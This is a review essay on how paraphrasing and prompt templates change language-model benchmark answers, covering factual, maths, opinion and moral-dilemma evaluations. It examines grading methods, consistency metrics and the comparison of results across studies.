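Measuring the average effect of wording over a benchmark takes only two phrasings per question, each run twice. With 1,200 responses, this design covers 300 questions and can estimate all three variance terms. Deciding whether a model is dependable on one question takes many more phrasings. If the model fails on a fifth of all possible phrasings, five phrasings chosen at random will include at least one failure 67 percent of the time, and ten will include one 89 percent of the time.

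## How much wording changes factual and mathematical answers

Hua and colleagues argue that most of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from how researchers graded the answers. Faghih and colleagues report that models often switch between right and wrong answers when only the wording of a question changes. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups reworded different parts of the prompt, and one measured averages while the other followed individual questions.

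### The case against the graders

Hua and colleagues kept each question the same and reworded the template around it. For SimpleQA, they put an encouraging sentence before the question, such as one asking the model to act like a detective. Their templates for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, include one styled as a game show and one as a military briefing.

One study tested four small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three proprietary ones. When it scored the open-weight models on ARC-Challenge by the probability each assigned to the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. In one case, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of the four models. When a judge instead compared the models'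 written responses with the answer key, Gemma-2's standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

Under some templates, probability scoring gave Gemma-2 an accuracy of 25 percent, no better than guessing on questions with four options. This is probably because the model would have started its reply with something other than a label. One template asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option", so a model that follows this instruction won't start with "B", even if it is sure that B is the answer.

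Rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Models | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open-weight | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open-weight | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 open-weight | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 proprietary | 0.59 | 0.87 |
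| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The usual scoring method is option probabilities for the first three benchmarks, word overlap for NarrativeQA, and a rule-based checker with symbolic comparison for MATH. On the first three, the researchers changed two things at once when they switched to a judge, because they also began scoring written answers instead of probabilities. The MATH result suggests that rule-based scoring is not itself a problem, since a good checker gave rankings as steady as the judge's. Word overlap is cruder. It gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference is "50 years", so a template that leads a model to spell out numbers will lower its score.

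Even with a judge, the correlation on GPQA-Diamond is still low, at 0.50. Judges can also add variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash was both a tested model and the main judge. When it graded its own answers on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, so most of the variation under Gemini's grading came from the grading itself.

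Hua and colleagues found the same effect in an older model, Llama-2 7B. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points when they switched from probability scoring to a judge. This is good evidence that probability scoring had exaggerated the effect of templates on average accuracy for years.

### Steady averages with unsteady answers

A model's average accuracy can stay steady while many of its individual answers change. Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, but when people marked its responses to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates, seven of the questions (14 percent) had right responses under some templates and wrong ones under others. Across all six benchmarks, this happened with 27 percent of the sampled questions.

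A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same across templates even when many of its individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 860 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions the same way under every template, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 140 right under any given template. The number of right answers among those 140 will have a standard deviation of about 6 (√(140 × 0.25)), which is 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on the whole benchmark.

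Hua and colleagues treat the human marking as further evidence that templates have little effect, since 73 percent of questions got the same mark every time. This is reasonable for comparing average scores. But the mark changed on the other 27 percent of questions, which is a high share for someone who needs a particular answer to be right, though some of those changes may be run-to-run variation.

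### Rewording the questions themselves

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions and had 13 models write out their answers. They didn't use option probabilities, so their results can't come from the main fault that Hua and colleagues identified. Four language models judged the factual answers, and a verdict counted only if at least three agreed. For mathematics, the researchers converted equal values such as 0.25 and 1/4 to one form before comparing them.

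Average accuracy over all phrasings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wordings. The largest gap was 7.3 points, for Qwen-3 1.7B on MATH-500. Results on individual questions varied much more. A model's result on the original wording differed from its most frequent result on up to 23 percent of questions, and up to 47.6 percent of phrasing sets had mixed results.

Qwen-3 0.6B had the highest share of mixed sets on GSM8K, either 41 or 65 percent depending on which of the paper's conflicting all-right accuracies is used. The paper's all-right accuracies for GPT-4.1 also conflict.

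The researchers used greedy decoding but don't report running any prompt more than once, so an unknown part of the instability they found may be run-to-run variation. Hua and colleagues don't report repeat runs either.

### Right answers gained and lost

Some changes on factual questions are between a wrong answer and no answer. The clearest example is Qwen-3 0.6B, which answered no SimpleQA questions correctly, either in the original wording or by majority vote, but had a mismatch rate of 9.1 percent.

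Adding the right answers that the majority vote lost to those it gained gives the part of the mismatch that involves right answers:

| Model | SimpleQA, all changes | SimpleQA, right answers | TruthfulQA, all changes | TruthfulQA, right answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 9.1% | 0.0% | 21.9% | 9.6% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 21.8% | 1.1% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
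| Qwen-3 32B | 15.0% | 2.0% | 13.7% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.1% | 4.9% |

Only about half of the 23.1 percent change rate on TruthfulQA comes from changes to or from a right answer. On SimpleQA, small models get so few questions right that nearly all of their changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. These changes still matter to users, because a false answer can do more harm than no answer. They show that wording affects whether a model attempts a question, which is different from whether it can recall the fact.

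The two mathematics benchmarks score answers only as right or wrong, so every mismatch is between a right answer and a wrong one. Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study, reaches a mismatch rate of 23.3 percent on MATH-500, but on only 129 questions. GPT-4.1's rates are 3 to 5 percent in mathematics and 8 to 9 percent on factual questions.

### One model in both studies

Both studies tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, which allows a rough comparison between rewording the template and rewording the question. When Hua and colleagues reworded the template, 12 percent of the questions got a right answer in some versions and a wrong answer or none in others. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the question, 14 percent did. The first figure comes from only 50 questions, so the difference means little.

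In mathematics, the template seems to have mattered more than paraphrasing. Of the MATH questions, 32 percent were marked correct with some of the 12 templates and incorrect with others. On MATH-500, the figure across paraphrases was between 7 and 12 percent, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. These results suggest that changing either the template or the phrasing can affect whether an answer is correct.

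The effect on MATH was probably large partly because Hua and colleagues changed both the instructions and the worked examples at the start of each prompt from one template to the next. Some pairs of templates have the same wording and differ only in their examples. Markers also had to count any ambiguous answer as wrong, so an unclear format under one template could have produced a mixed result.

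### A loss that every model shares

Unusually, average accuracy on GSM8K was lower than original accuracy for all 13 models in the main comparison, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Qwen-3 0.6B lost 4.4 points and Qwen-3 32B lost 5.4, though the larger model was right far more often. Majority-vote accuracy changed much less for most models. GPT-4.1's original accuracy was 94.0 percent, its average accuracy was 89.7 percent, and its majority-vote accuracy was 93.6 percent.

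Strong and weak models had similar losses, which suggests that something in the paraphrases affected every model, since strong models should have lost less if they coped better with new wording. Faulty paraphrases are a plausible cause, because human annotators disagreed with the pipeline on 7.6 percent of GSM8K pairs, more than on any other benchmark. If all of those were paraphrases with a changed answer, a model that answered 94 percent of the original questions correctly would score about 87 percent on the paraphrases. The majority vote would hardly change, because the answers to the other paraphrases would easily outnumber the answer to one faulty paraphrase.

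This explanation is hard to confirm from the published results. If average accuracy on GSM8K recovered under a stricter filter, faulty paraphrases would be the likely cause. The researchers applied such a filter, but their table for it gives only mismatch rates and majority-vote accuracy.

Another possible cause is that the models saw the original questions during training and remember the answers. Faghih and colleagues argue that memory can't be the full explanation, because models also correctly answered some paraphrases of questions they got wrong in the original wording. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 19.4 percent of the original GSM8K questions, and the majority vote was right for more than a third of those.

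That argument rules out memorisation as the only cause, but models could still have memorised some answers alongside ordinary instability. If memorised answers were common, rewording should lower accuracy on most paraphrases of a question, and so lower majority-vote accuracy too. Majority-vote accuracy changed only slightly, which is evidence against a large effect, although voting also removes some random errors and could hide part of it.

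### Paraphrases compared with typing errors

Romanou and colleagues tested paraphrases alongside other changes to the prompt. For each type of change, they report how many points a model lost under the most harmful version, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives their results for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Paraphrasing | Word manipulation | Padding | Added text |
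|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 |

GPT-5 was the only model whose score fell by a point or more when questions were paraphrased. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2 to 3 points higher on paraphrases than on the original wordings.

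Word manipulation caused larger losses, but the test was severe. The typo setting gave each word a 50 percent chance of being altered. Another version, which caused Claude Opus 4.5's largest loss, had a 10 percent chance of inserting up to ten spaces after each character. Few users write text this hard to read, so the losses are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary typing mistakes.

The type of paraphrase made little difference. Synonym changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.08 points and grammatical changes lowered it by 0.38. GPT-5's score fell by 4.83 and 5.66 points, respectively. Kostić and colleagues found a larger effect of synonyms on MMLU, which may come from disguised technical terms in their paraphrases, though the two studies also used different models to write them.

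Much of GPT-5's 5.66-point loss on paraphrased prompts may have little to do with paraphrasing. GPT-5 also lost nearly 4 points when Romanou and colleagues only added spaces around punctuation, and between 3.5 and 4.1 points when they merged words, split words, gave it a persona or added an emotional phrase. It may be sensitive to any change, or its score on the original prompts may have been high by chance. The researchers ran each prompt once, so their data don't show which explanation is right.

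GPT-5 was also tested in an unusual setting, with minimal reasoning, where it scored 74.0 percent on the original questions, less than Qwen-3 8B at 78.5 percent. With longer reasoning, it could lose a different amount of accuracy when questions are reworded. The newest models in these comparisons, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for later models.

### Unreadable answers in Brittlebench

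The argument about graders also applies to Brittlebench. On its multiple-choice questions, the models had to put the letter of their answer inside a pair of tags, and a program read only the text between the tags. A model that picked the right option but omitted the tags would get no credit.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent when the prompt included worked examples and the researchers put quotation marks around it, and 16.2 percent when given a persona. Both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, most likely because the model often failed to produce an answer that the program could read.

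The study's headline loss of up to about 21 percent comes from Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt, and answers the grader could not read probably account for much of it. This problem casts less doubt on the finding that paraphrasing causes only small losses, because a grader that rejects oddly formatted answers would usually make losses look larger.

Models can also copy altered words from a prompt into their answers, as they did on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When a word in the question was split, the variable name in the code was split too, so the code didn't run and failed its tests even though its logic was sound. These failures don't show that the models misunderstood the questions.

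### Whether rankings survive

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on paraphrases of six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that scores fell significantly while rankings stayed fairly stable. They conclude that benchmarks are reasonable for comparing models but overstate how well the models will do on questions that are worded differently.

Lunardi and colleagues read each model's answer from its single most probable next token, which resembles the probability scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. The objection is weaker here because Lunardi and colleagues reworded only the questions and kept a fixed template that always asked for the number of an option.

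The choice of models made a stable ranking likely. Average accuracy on the original questions ranged from 24 percent to 87 percent, and a rewording that lowers accuracy by a few points can't reorder models that are 20 points apart. Six of the models scored at chance level, with almost identical results on every benchmark, so they may have chosen the same option number regardless of the question. If so, they would stay at the bottom under any paraphrase.

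Romanou and colleagues found less stable rankings among more closely matched models. They ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark and found that a single change to the prompt altered the order in 63 percent of cases, including those where only two adjacent models swapped places. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases and between 0.63 and 0.67 for added quotation marks and line breaks.

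In results from Faghih and colleagues, rephrasing questions reversed the ranking of two models with similar scores. On the original GSM8K questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.9 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 94.0. Averaged over all phrasings, GPT-4.1 led by 89.7 to 89.6. Neither gap is large enough to show that one model is better at these problems, so the reversal matters only if readers treat small leaderboard gaps as meaningful. Large differences between models usually remain when questions are paraphrased.

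### Larger models

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, each with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of steps before answering. The table gives the mismatch rate in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 / 28.4 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 |
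| 1.7 billion | 21.8 / 13.7 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 / 18.8 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 / 20.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 / 19.2 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 / 20.5 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 |

Without reasoning, larger models generally changed their results less often. Most of the improvement had occurred by 14 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly less stable than the 14-billion-parameter model on three of the four benchmarks.

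Part of this improvement follows from higher accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right can rarely switch between right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, higher accuracy may explain the whole improvement. Two answers picked at random from all of the smallest model's answers would differ in correctness 49 percent of the time. Its answers to two phrasings of the same question differed in correctness 23 percent of the time, a little under half as often. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures are 20 and 9 percent, so the ratio is almost the same.

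Romanou and colleagues found something similar with a wider range of changes. Variance within questions made up roughly half of the total for most open-weight models, large or small. However, faulty paraphrases would raise this share most in strong models, because they make few other mistakes. On MATH-500, where human annotators found fewer faults in the paraphrases, the share was lower for the 14-billion-parameter model (about 16 percent) than for the smallest (26 percent). Larger models may therefore be more consistent than their accuracy alone would predict, at least on that benchmark.

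### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate for every size of Qwen-3 on both mathematics benchmarks. The largest proportional drop was for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, where the rate fell from 11.9 to 1.6 percent as accuracy rose from 80.7 to 98.4 percent. Working through a problem in steps may give a model more chance to recover from awkward wording.

The rate also fell on TruthfulQA, but that comparison is less reliable because the results with reasoning cover fewer questions (between 226 and 293) than those without it (between 343 and 388). The missing questions may include many on which the judges couldn't agree. If the model was also least stable on those questions, leaving them out would make reasoning look more helpful than it is.

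On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six model sizes. The smallest model declined to answer 90 percent of the original questions without reasoning, but only 38 percent with it. Most of its new attempts were wrong, and its accuracy rose only from 0 to 0.7 percent. Because it attempted many more questions, its results had more room to vary. More attempts can't fully explain the higher mismatch rates, though, since the 8-billion-parameter model declined more questions with reasoning and still became less stable.

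SimpleQA tests recall of isolated facts, and a model usually can't work out a fact it hasn't learned. Reasoning about an unfamiliar name may lead to a guess on one wording and a refusal on another. This plausibly explains why reasoning helps more with mathematics than with recall, although one family of models is limited evidence for a general rule.

Romanou and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning in Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typos, missing common words and extra spaces. With reasoning, the average loss of accuracy fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points, or about 15 percent. The altered prompts also led to worse reasoning, according to a GPT-5 judge. The test didn't include paraphrases, which had lowered Claude's accuracy so little that reasoning could hardly have reduced the loss.

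### Training on paraphrases

Researchers can also train models to handle new wordings, as Choi proposes in *RoParQ* alongside the XParaCon score. They need to judge such training on accuracy as well as consistency.

The fine-tuning experiment in *Hallucination-R1*, described earlier, shows why both measures matter. After training on difficult paraphrases, Qwen3-8B answered about three times as many factual questions correctly in every wording, but fewer correctly in at least one wording. A developer who needs dependable answers would probably accept that tradeoff, but one who plans to ask each question several ways and look for the best answer might not.

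### Asking a model to paraphrase for itself

Faghih and colleagues tried a method that requires no training, in which each model writes several paraphrases of a question and then answers it with those paraphrases in view. If a model has learned a fact but fails to produce it in response to one wording, another wording might help. They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA. Each table cell gives the result with the ordinary prompt, then with self-paraphrasing. The last column excludes questions that the model declined to answer.

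| Model | Right | Wrong | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
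| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

With self-paraphrasing, six of the seven models gave more right answers, which the researchers take as a sign that it helps models use knowledge they already have. But for five of those six, wrong answers increased by more than right ones. GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7. Although the models were told to say when they didn't know, most declined far fewer questions than before.

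The simplest explanation for those five models is that self-paraphrasing made them guess more often, and a few of the extra guesses were right. GPT-4.1 best supports the researchers' view, since its right answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong answers by only 0.2. GPT-4o gave fewer right answers but was more accurate on the questions it attempted, because it declined to answer more often.

A fairer test would compare self-paraphrasing with a prompt that encourages the model to attempt more questions. If both produced the same number of right answers, that would suggest the paraphrases added nothing. The experiment also used only one wording of each question, so it doesn't show whether self-paraphrasing makes a model's answers more consistent when a user rewords the question.

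## Opinions and moral judgements, which have no answer key

The question "Should fireworks be allowed in city parks?" has no reference answer, so a researcher can't mark a model's reply right or wrong. The researcher can only use scores that compare answers with each other, and consistency becomes the main check on any claim about a model's opinions. If a model says yes to one wording and no to an equivalent one, a researcher who tried only the first would report that the model supports fireworks in parks, even though its answer depended on the wording.

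An answer that changes with the wording is poor evidence that a model holds an opinion. Consistency alone doesn't establish one either, because the model may only be repeating a common phrase from its training data.

### The same position in opposite words

"Should fireworks be banned in city parks?" is a reversal of the question about allowing them, not a paraphrase, because a person with a settled view has to answer yes to one and no to the other.

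| Should they be allowed? | Should they be banned? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | supports allowing them |
| no | yes | supports a ban |
| yes | yes | a contradiction, perhaps from a habit of agreeing |
| no | no | a contradiction, or a middle position such as licensed displays only |
| neither | neither | no position, or one that doesn't fit "yes" or "no" |

A researcher therefore has to convert each answer into a position before comparing answers. If a model says yes to three wordings that ask whether fireworks should be "allowed" and three that ask whether they should be "banned", a program that compares only the words will find perfect consistency, although the model has taken each side three times. If the researcher had used only the "allowed" wordings, the model would have appeared to support fireworks consistently.

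The middle position exists because "allowed" and "banned" are not exact opposites in ordinary use. "Should the city allow any fireworks in its parks?" and "Should the city ban all fireworks in its parks?" are closer to being opposites, since allowing some fireworks means not banning them all.

Adding "not" to a question causes a different problem. If a model answers "no" to "Should fireworks not be allowed in city parks?", the answer could mean that fireworks should be banned or that they should be allowed. Asking the model to reply "allow" or "ban" avoids this ambiguity.

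None of the four studies below reports a test with reversed questions, so in each of them a habit of agreeing, or of picking one kind of answer, could look like a stable opinion.

### Yes, no or neither

*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and five paraphrases of each. The models ran at temperature zero and had to answer with exactly "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

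For each question, the researchers calculated the share of paraphrases to which each model gave its most common answer. The average was about 91 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner, slightly lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and about 90 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower.

These percentages make models look more consistent than they are. A model that answered yes or no by coin toss would average 69 percent, because at least three of its five answers would always match. A model that scores 90 percent could still answer one of the five paraphrases differently from the other four on as many as half of the questions.

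The models differed more clearly on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Between the original questions and their paraphrases, kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three steadier models, but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Those two also matched each other's answers 92.9 percent of the time, possibly because both answered yes to nearly every question. A model that answers yes 90 percent of the time will give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase 82 percent of the time by chance, so even 87.5 percent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.31. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often each model gave each answer, but reversed questions would test it.

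Claude's answers were consistent, but they agreed with the other models' answers only 33 to 48 percent of the time. Claude may have said "no" more often than the other models did, or it may often have said "neither". In the second case, its high consistency would partly come from regularly declining to take sides.

Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable, because a paraphrase can change what a question asks. One of the authors checked every paraphrase and corrected about 7 percent, but a published example shows how hard such checking is. The original question asks whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether governments should "eliminate tuition fees", and another whether it would "be fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could think free university would be fair but too expensive for the government, and tuition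 is only one of a student's financial burdens. A checker can look up whether two versions of a factual question have the same right answer, but with a question of opinion has to imagine whether any sensible person could answer the two versions differently.

Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training and design affect consistency more than size does. Their data can't establish this, because the five models differ in many ways and only Llama's size is public. They also didn't repeat any prompts, so some of the changes they attribute to wording may be variation between runs.

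### Who should the car save?

An earlier study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, used moral dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The car will kill one of two groups, such as a boy or an elderly man, and the model has to choose which to save. The paraphrase test gave two Llama 3 models five rewordings of the prompt in 14 languages. At least four of the five rewordings produced the same choice in 75.9 percent of cases. Random choices would do this 37.5 percent of the time, so the models were well above chance but still far from fully consistent.

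The rewordings changed only the opening sentence, which describes the brake failure. Most still said that someone will die, but one said only that the two sides are "at risk". That makes death less certain, which could matter to someone weighing one life against several.

In another test, the researchers swapped the order of the two groups, and the two Llama 3 models kept their choice 94 to 96 percent of the time. Rewording the opening seems to have had more effect than changing the order, although the two tests may not have covered the same languages.

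### Wording compared with chance and with other models

People often use surveys of language models to compare them, for example to say that one model's values are more traditional than another's. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether such comparisons are reliable. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust in other people. They ran one prompt ten times with different random seeds, then tried 30 versions of the instructions while keeping the survey question the same. For each model and question, they calculated

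noise ratio = (spread over runs + spread over wordings) / spread between models,

where each spread is a standard deviation. On a question about the importance of God, answered from 1 to 10, Gemma2-2B's answers had a spread of 1.62 over runs and 1.52 over wordings. The models' average answers had a spread of 1.90, so the ratio is 3.14 / 1.90 = 1.65. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

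The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable pairs of model and question (42 percent). This is a strict test, because adding two standard deviations overstates their combined effect when the sources of variation are independent. The usual formula for independent sources, the square root of the sum of squares, gives Gemma2-2B a ratio of 1.17 and would bring some of the 49 ratios below 1.

A high ratio means that a researcher can't use the question to tell the models apart, but it doesn't prove that a model lacks an opinion. If all 12 models held nearly the same view, the spread between them would be small, and even minor noise would push the ratio above 1.

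The 30 versions of the instructions told the model to answer as "an average human being", "a typical person", "a world citizen" and so on, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. These template changes are not all equivalent, since a world citizen may have different views from an average person. A model that follows the instructions may also be estimating what people think rather than giving its own view. If so, even the same answer to all 30 versions would be weak evidence about the model's values.

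Tone alone had large effects on some models. Nguyen and Ahmad placed each model on a two-dimensional map that researchers use to compare countries' values. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of 29 alternative instructions. The study counted changes from the answer to one chosen prompt, so the rate can depend on which prompt was chosen. If that prompt and four others produced one answer and the remaining 25 produced another, the rate of change would be 86 percent. Starting from one of the 25 would give 17 percent for the same set of answers. Without an answer key, there is no reason to prefer one wording as the starting point, so it is safer to compare all pairs of prompts.

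### A dog, an e-book reader and 262 paraphrases

The most careful paraphrase check of the four found no clear effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProtectionBench, a set of 285 short dilemmas. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimeters of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. The model must say which it would deal with first. The dog is in little danger and the device may be ruined, but the researchers do not treat either choice as morally correct.

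Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each dilemma once. Two other models then judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and conditions, used natural English and really changed the wording. Both accepted 262 of the 285 rewrites. The researchers read 50 of the rewrites and found no changes of meaning. They ran each accepted rewrite four times on four models and compared the results with four runs of the original.

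| Model | Person or animal first, original | After rewording | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, so the study detected no reliable shift. The intervals for DeepSeek and Kimi make a large average effect unlikely, but Jev's is so wide that a drop of 20 points is still possible.

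For the three models that write free text, one set of judges labelled the original answers and a different judge labelled the answers to the paraphrases, so the graders also changed with the wording. This probably had little effect, because the first two judges agreed on 99.3 percent of the original answers from the text models that the researchers ran through online services.

These averages can hide changes on individual dilemmas, as they can with factual questions. The models' answers also varied without any rewording. When given the identical prompt four times, DeepSeek switched between the two choices at least once on 35 percent of the original dilemmas. The paraphrase check left out the three models in the benchmark whose answers varied most, including MiniMax M3, which switched on 75 percent of dilemmas.

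### How coding creates or hides inconsistency

Models asked for an opinion often refuse, hedge or say "neither", and the researcher has to decide how to categorise those replies. Suppose a model answers five paraphrases of the fireworks question with "yes", "yes", "yes, but only with a permit", "neither" and a refusal.

| Coding rule | Most common result | Share of coded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the first word and leave out "neither" and refusals | yes | 100% (3 of 3) |
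| Read the first word and count "neither" and refusals together | yes | 60% (3 of 5) |
| Count the hedge, "neither" and the refusal together as "no clear position" | no clear position | 60% (3 of 5) |
| Give each kind of reply its own category | yes | 40% (2 of 5) |

The same answers can make the model look perfectly consistent or badly inconsistent, and one rule even changes its reported position.

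Li and colleagues' judges label a response "unknown" if the model refuses, tries to do both things at once or doesn't settle on a first action. An unknown response never counts as a contradiction, so a model that chose one action once and refused three times would be scored as fully consistent, as would a model that never chose. This lenient rule makes sense for finding direct contradictions, but a researcher who uses it should also report how often the model made a choice.

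Nguyen and Ahmad take more care with refusals. Llama3.1-8B gave no usable answer to the questions on homosexuality and abortion under any of the 30 instructions. Coding this as zero variation would have made the model look most reliable on those two questions, so they left both out.

But their rule removes a pair only when fewer than two usable answers remain, so partial refusals can still produce misleading scores. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, answered a question about respect for authority in only 3 of 10 repeated runs and with 15 of 30 instructions. The answers it did give were identical, so it received a perfect noise ratio of 0.00 even though it failed to answer more than half the time.

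Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also distort the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first reworded the question about God because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused to answer it. With that wording, the question had the highest median noise ratio of the ten, at 1.45. When they restored the survey's own wording, the ratio fell to 0.95 and the refusals reappeared.

The trolley study put pressure on the models in another way, by beginning their answer with a statement that, if the car has to decide, "it should save...". This produces more choices to analyse, but choices the model would otherwise have declined to make are counted the same as any others. GPT-3 refused 12.1 percent of the time, and newer models refused much more often.

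### No settled position, or a qualified one

When a model's yes-or-no answer changes with the wording, the model may have no settled position, and small cues in the prompt may decide the answer. Or it may have a steady view that doesn't fit the format. If its view is that fireworks should be allowed only with a permit, neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate. It could answer yes when the wording suggests organised displays and no when the wording suggests teenagers with rockets, while its view of both stays the same.

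Several tests could distinguish these explanations.

| Test | No settled position | Qualified position |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model answer each wording in its own words | conclusions and conditions change | the same conditions appear each time |
| State the condition, as in "with a permit" | answers still change | answers become steady |
| Ask the reversed question | pairs often contradict each other | "no" to both, or "it depends" to both |

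A lenient judge of free-form answers would rate a model as consistent if it always replied "it depends on many factors", even though it had given no position. The judge should compare what the model says its answer depends on and what it would decide in each case. Evaluators also need to repeat the identical prompt, because a model that changes its answer without any rewording may be close to undecided.

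A researcher can also change the facts and check that the answer changes to match. In one ProtectionBench control, the cat falls from a high balcony instead of jumping onto a carpet, and the porcelain cup falls into a padded box. Across ten dilemmas altered like this, every model put the person or animal first at least 85 percent of the time. This suggests that the models respond to the danger described, although ten dilemmas are few and the danger in them is obvious.

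The parser may also cause some of the noise. GPT-4o had a median noise ratio of 1.14, compared with 0.00 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini under the same procedure. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may hedge or rephrase its numerical answers in ways that their parser counts as different responses, but they have no direct evidence for this. Reading the raw responses would be a simple way to check.

None of the four studies compared forced and free answers to the same questions, so it is unknown how much of the instability they found comes from unsettled positions and how much from qualified positions forced into a single word or number.
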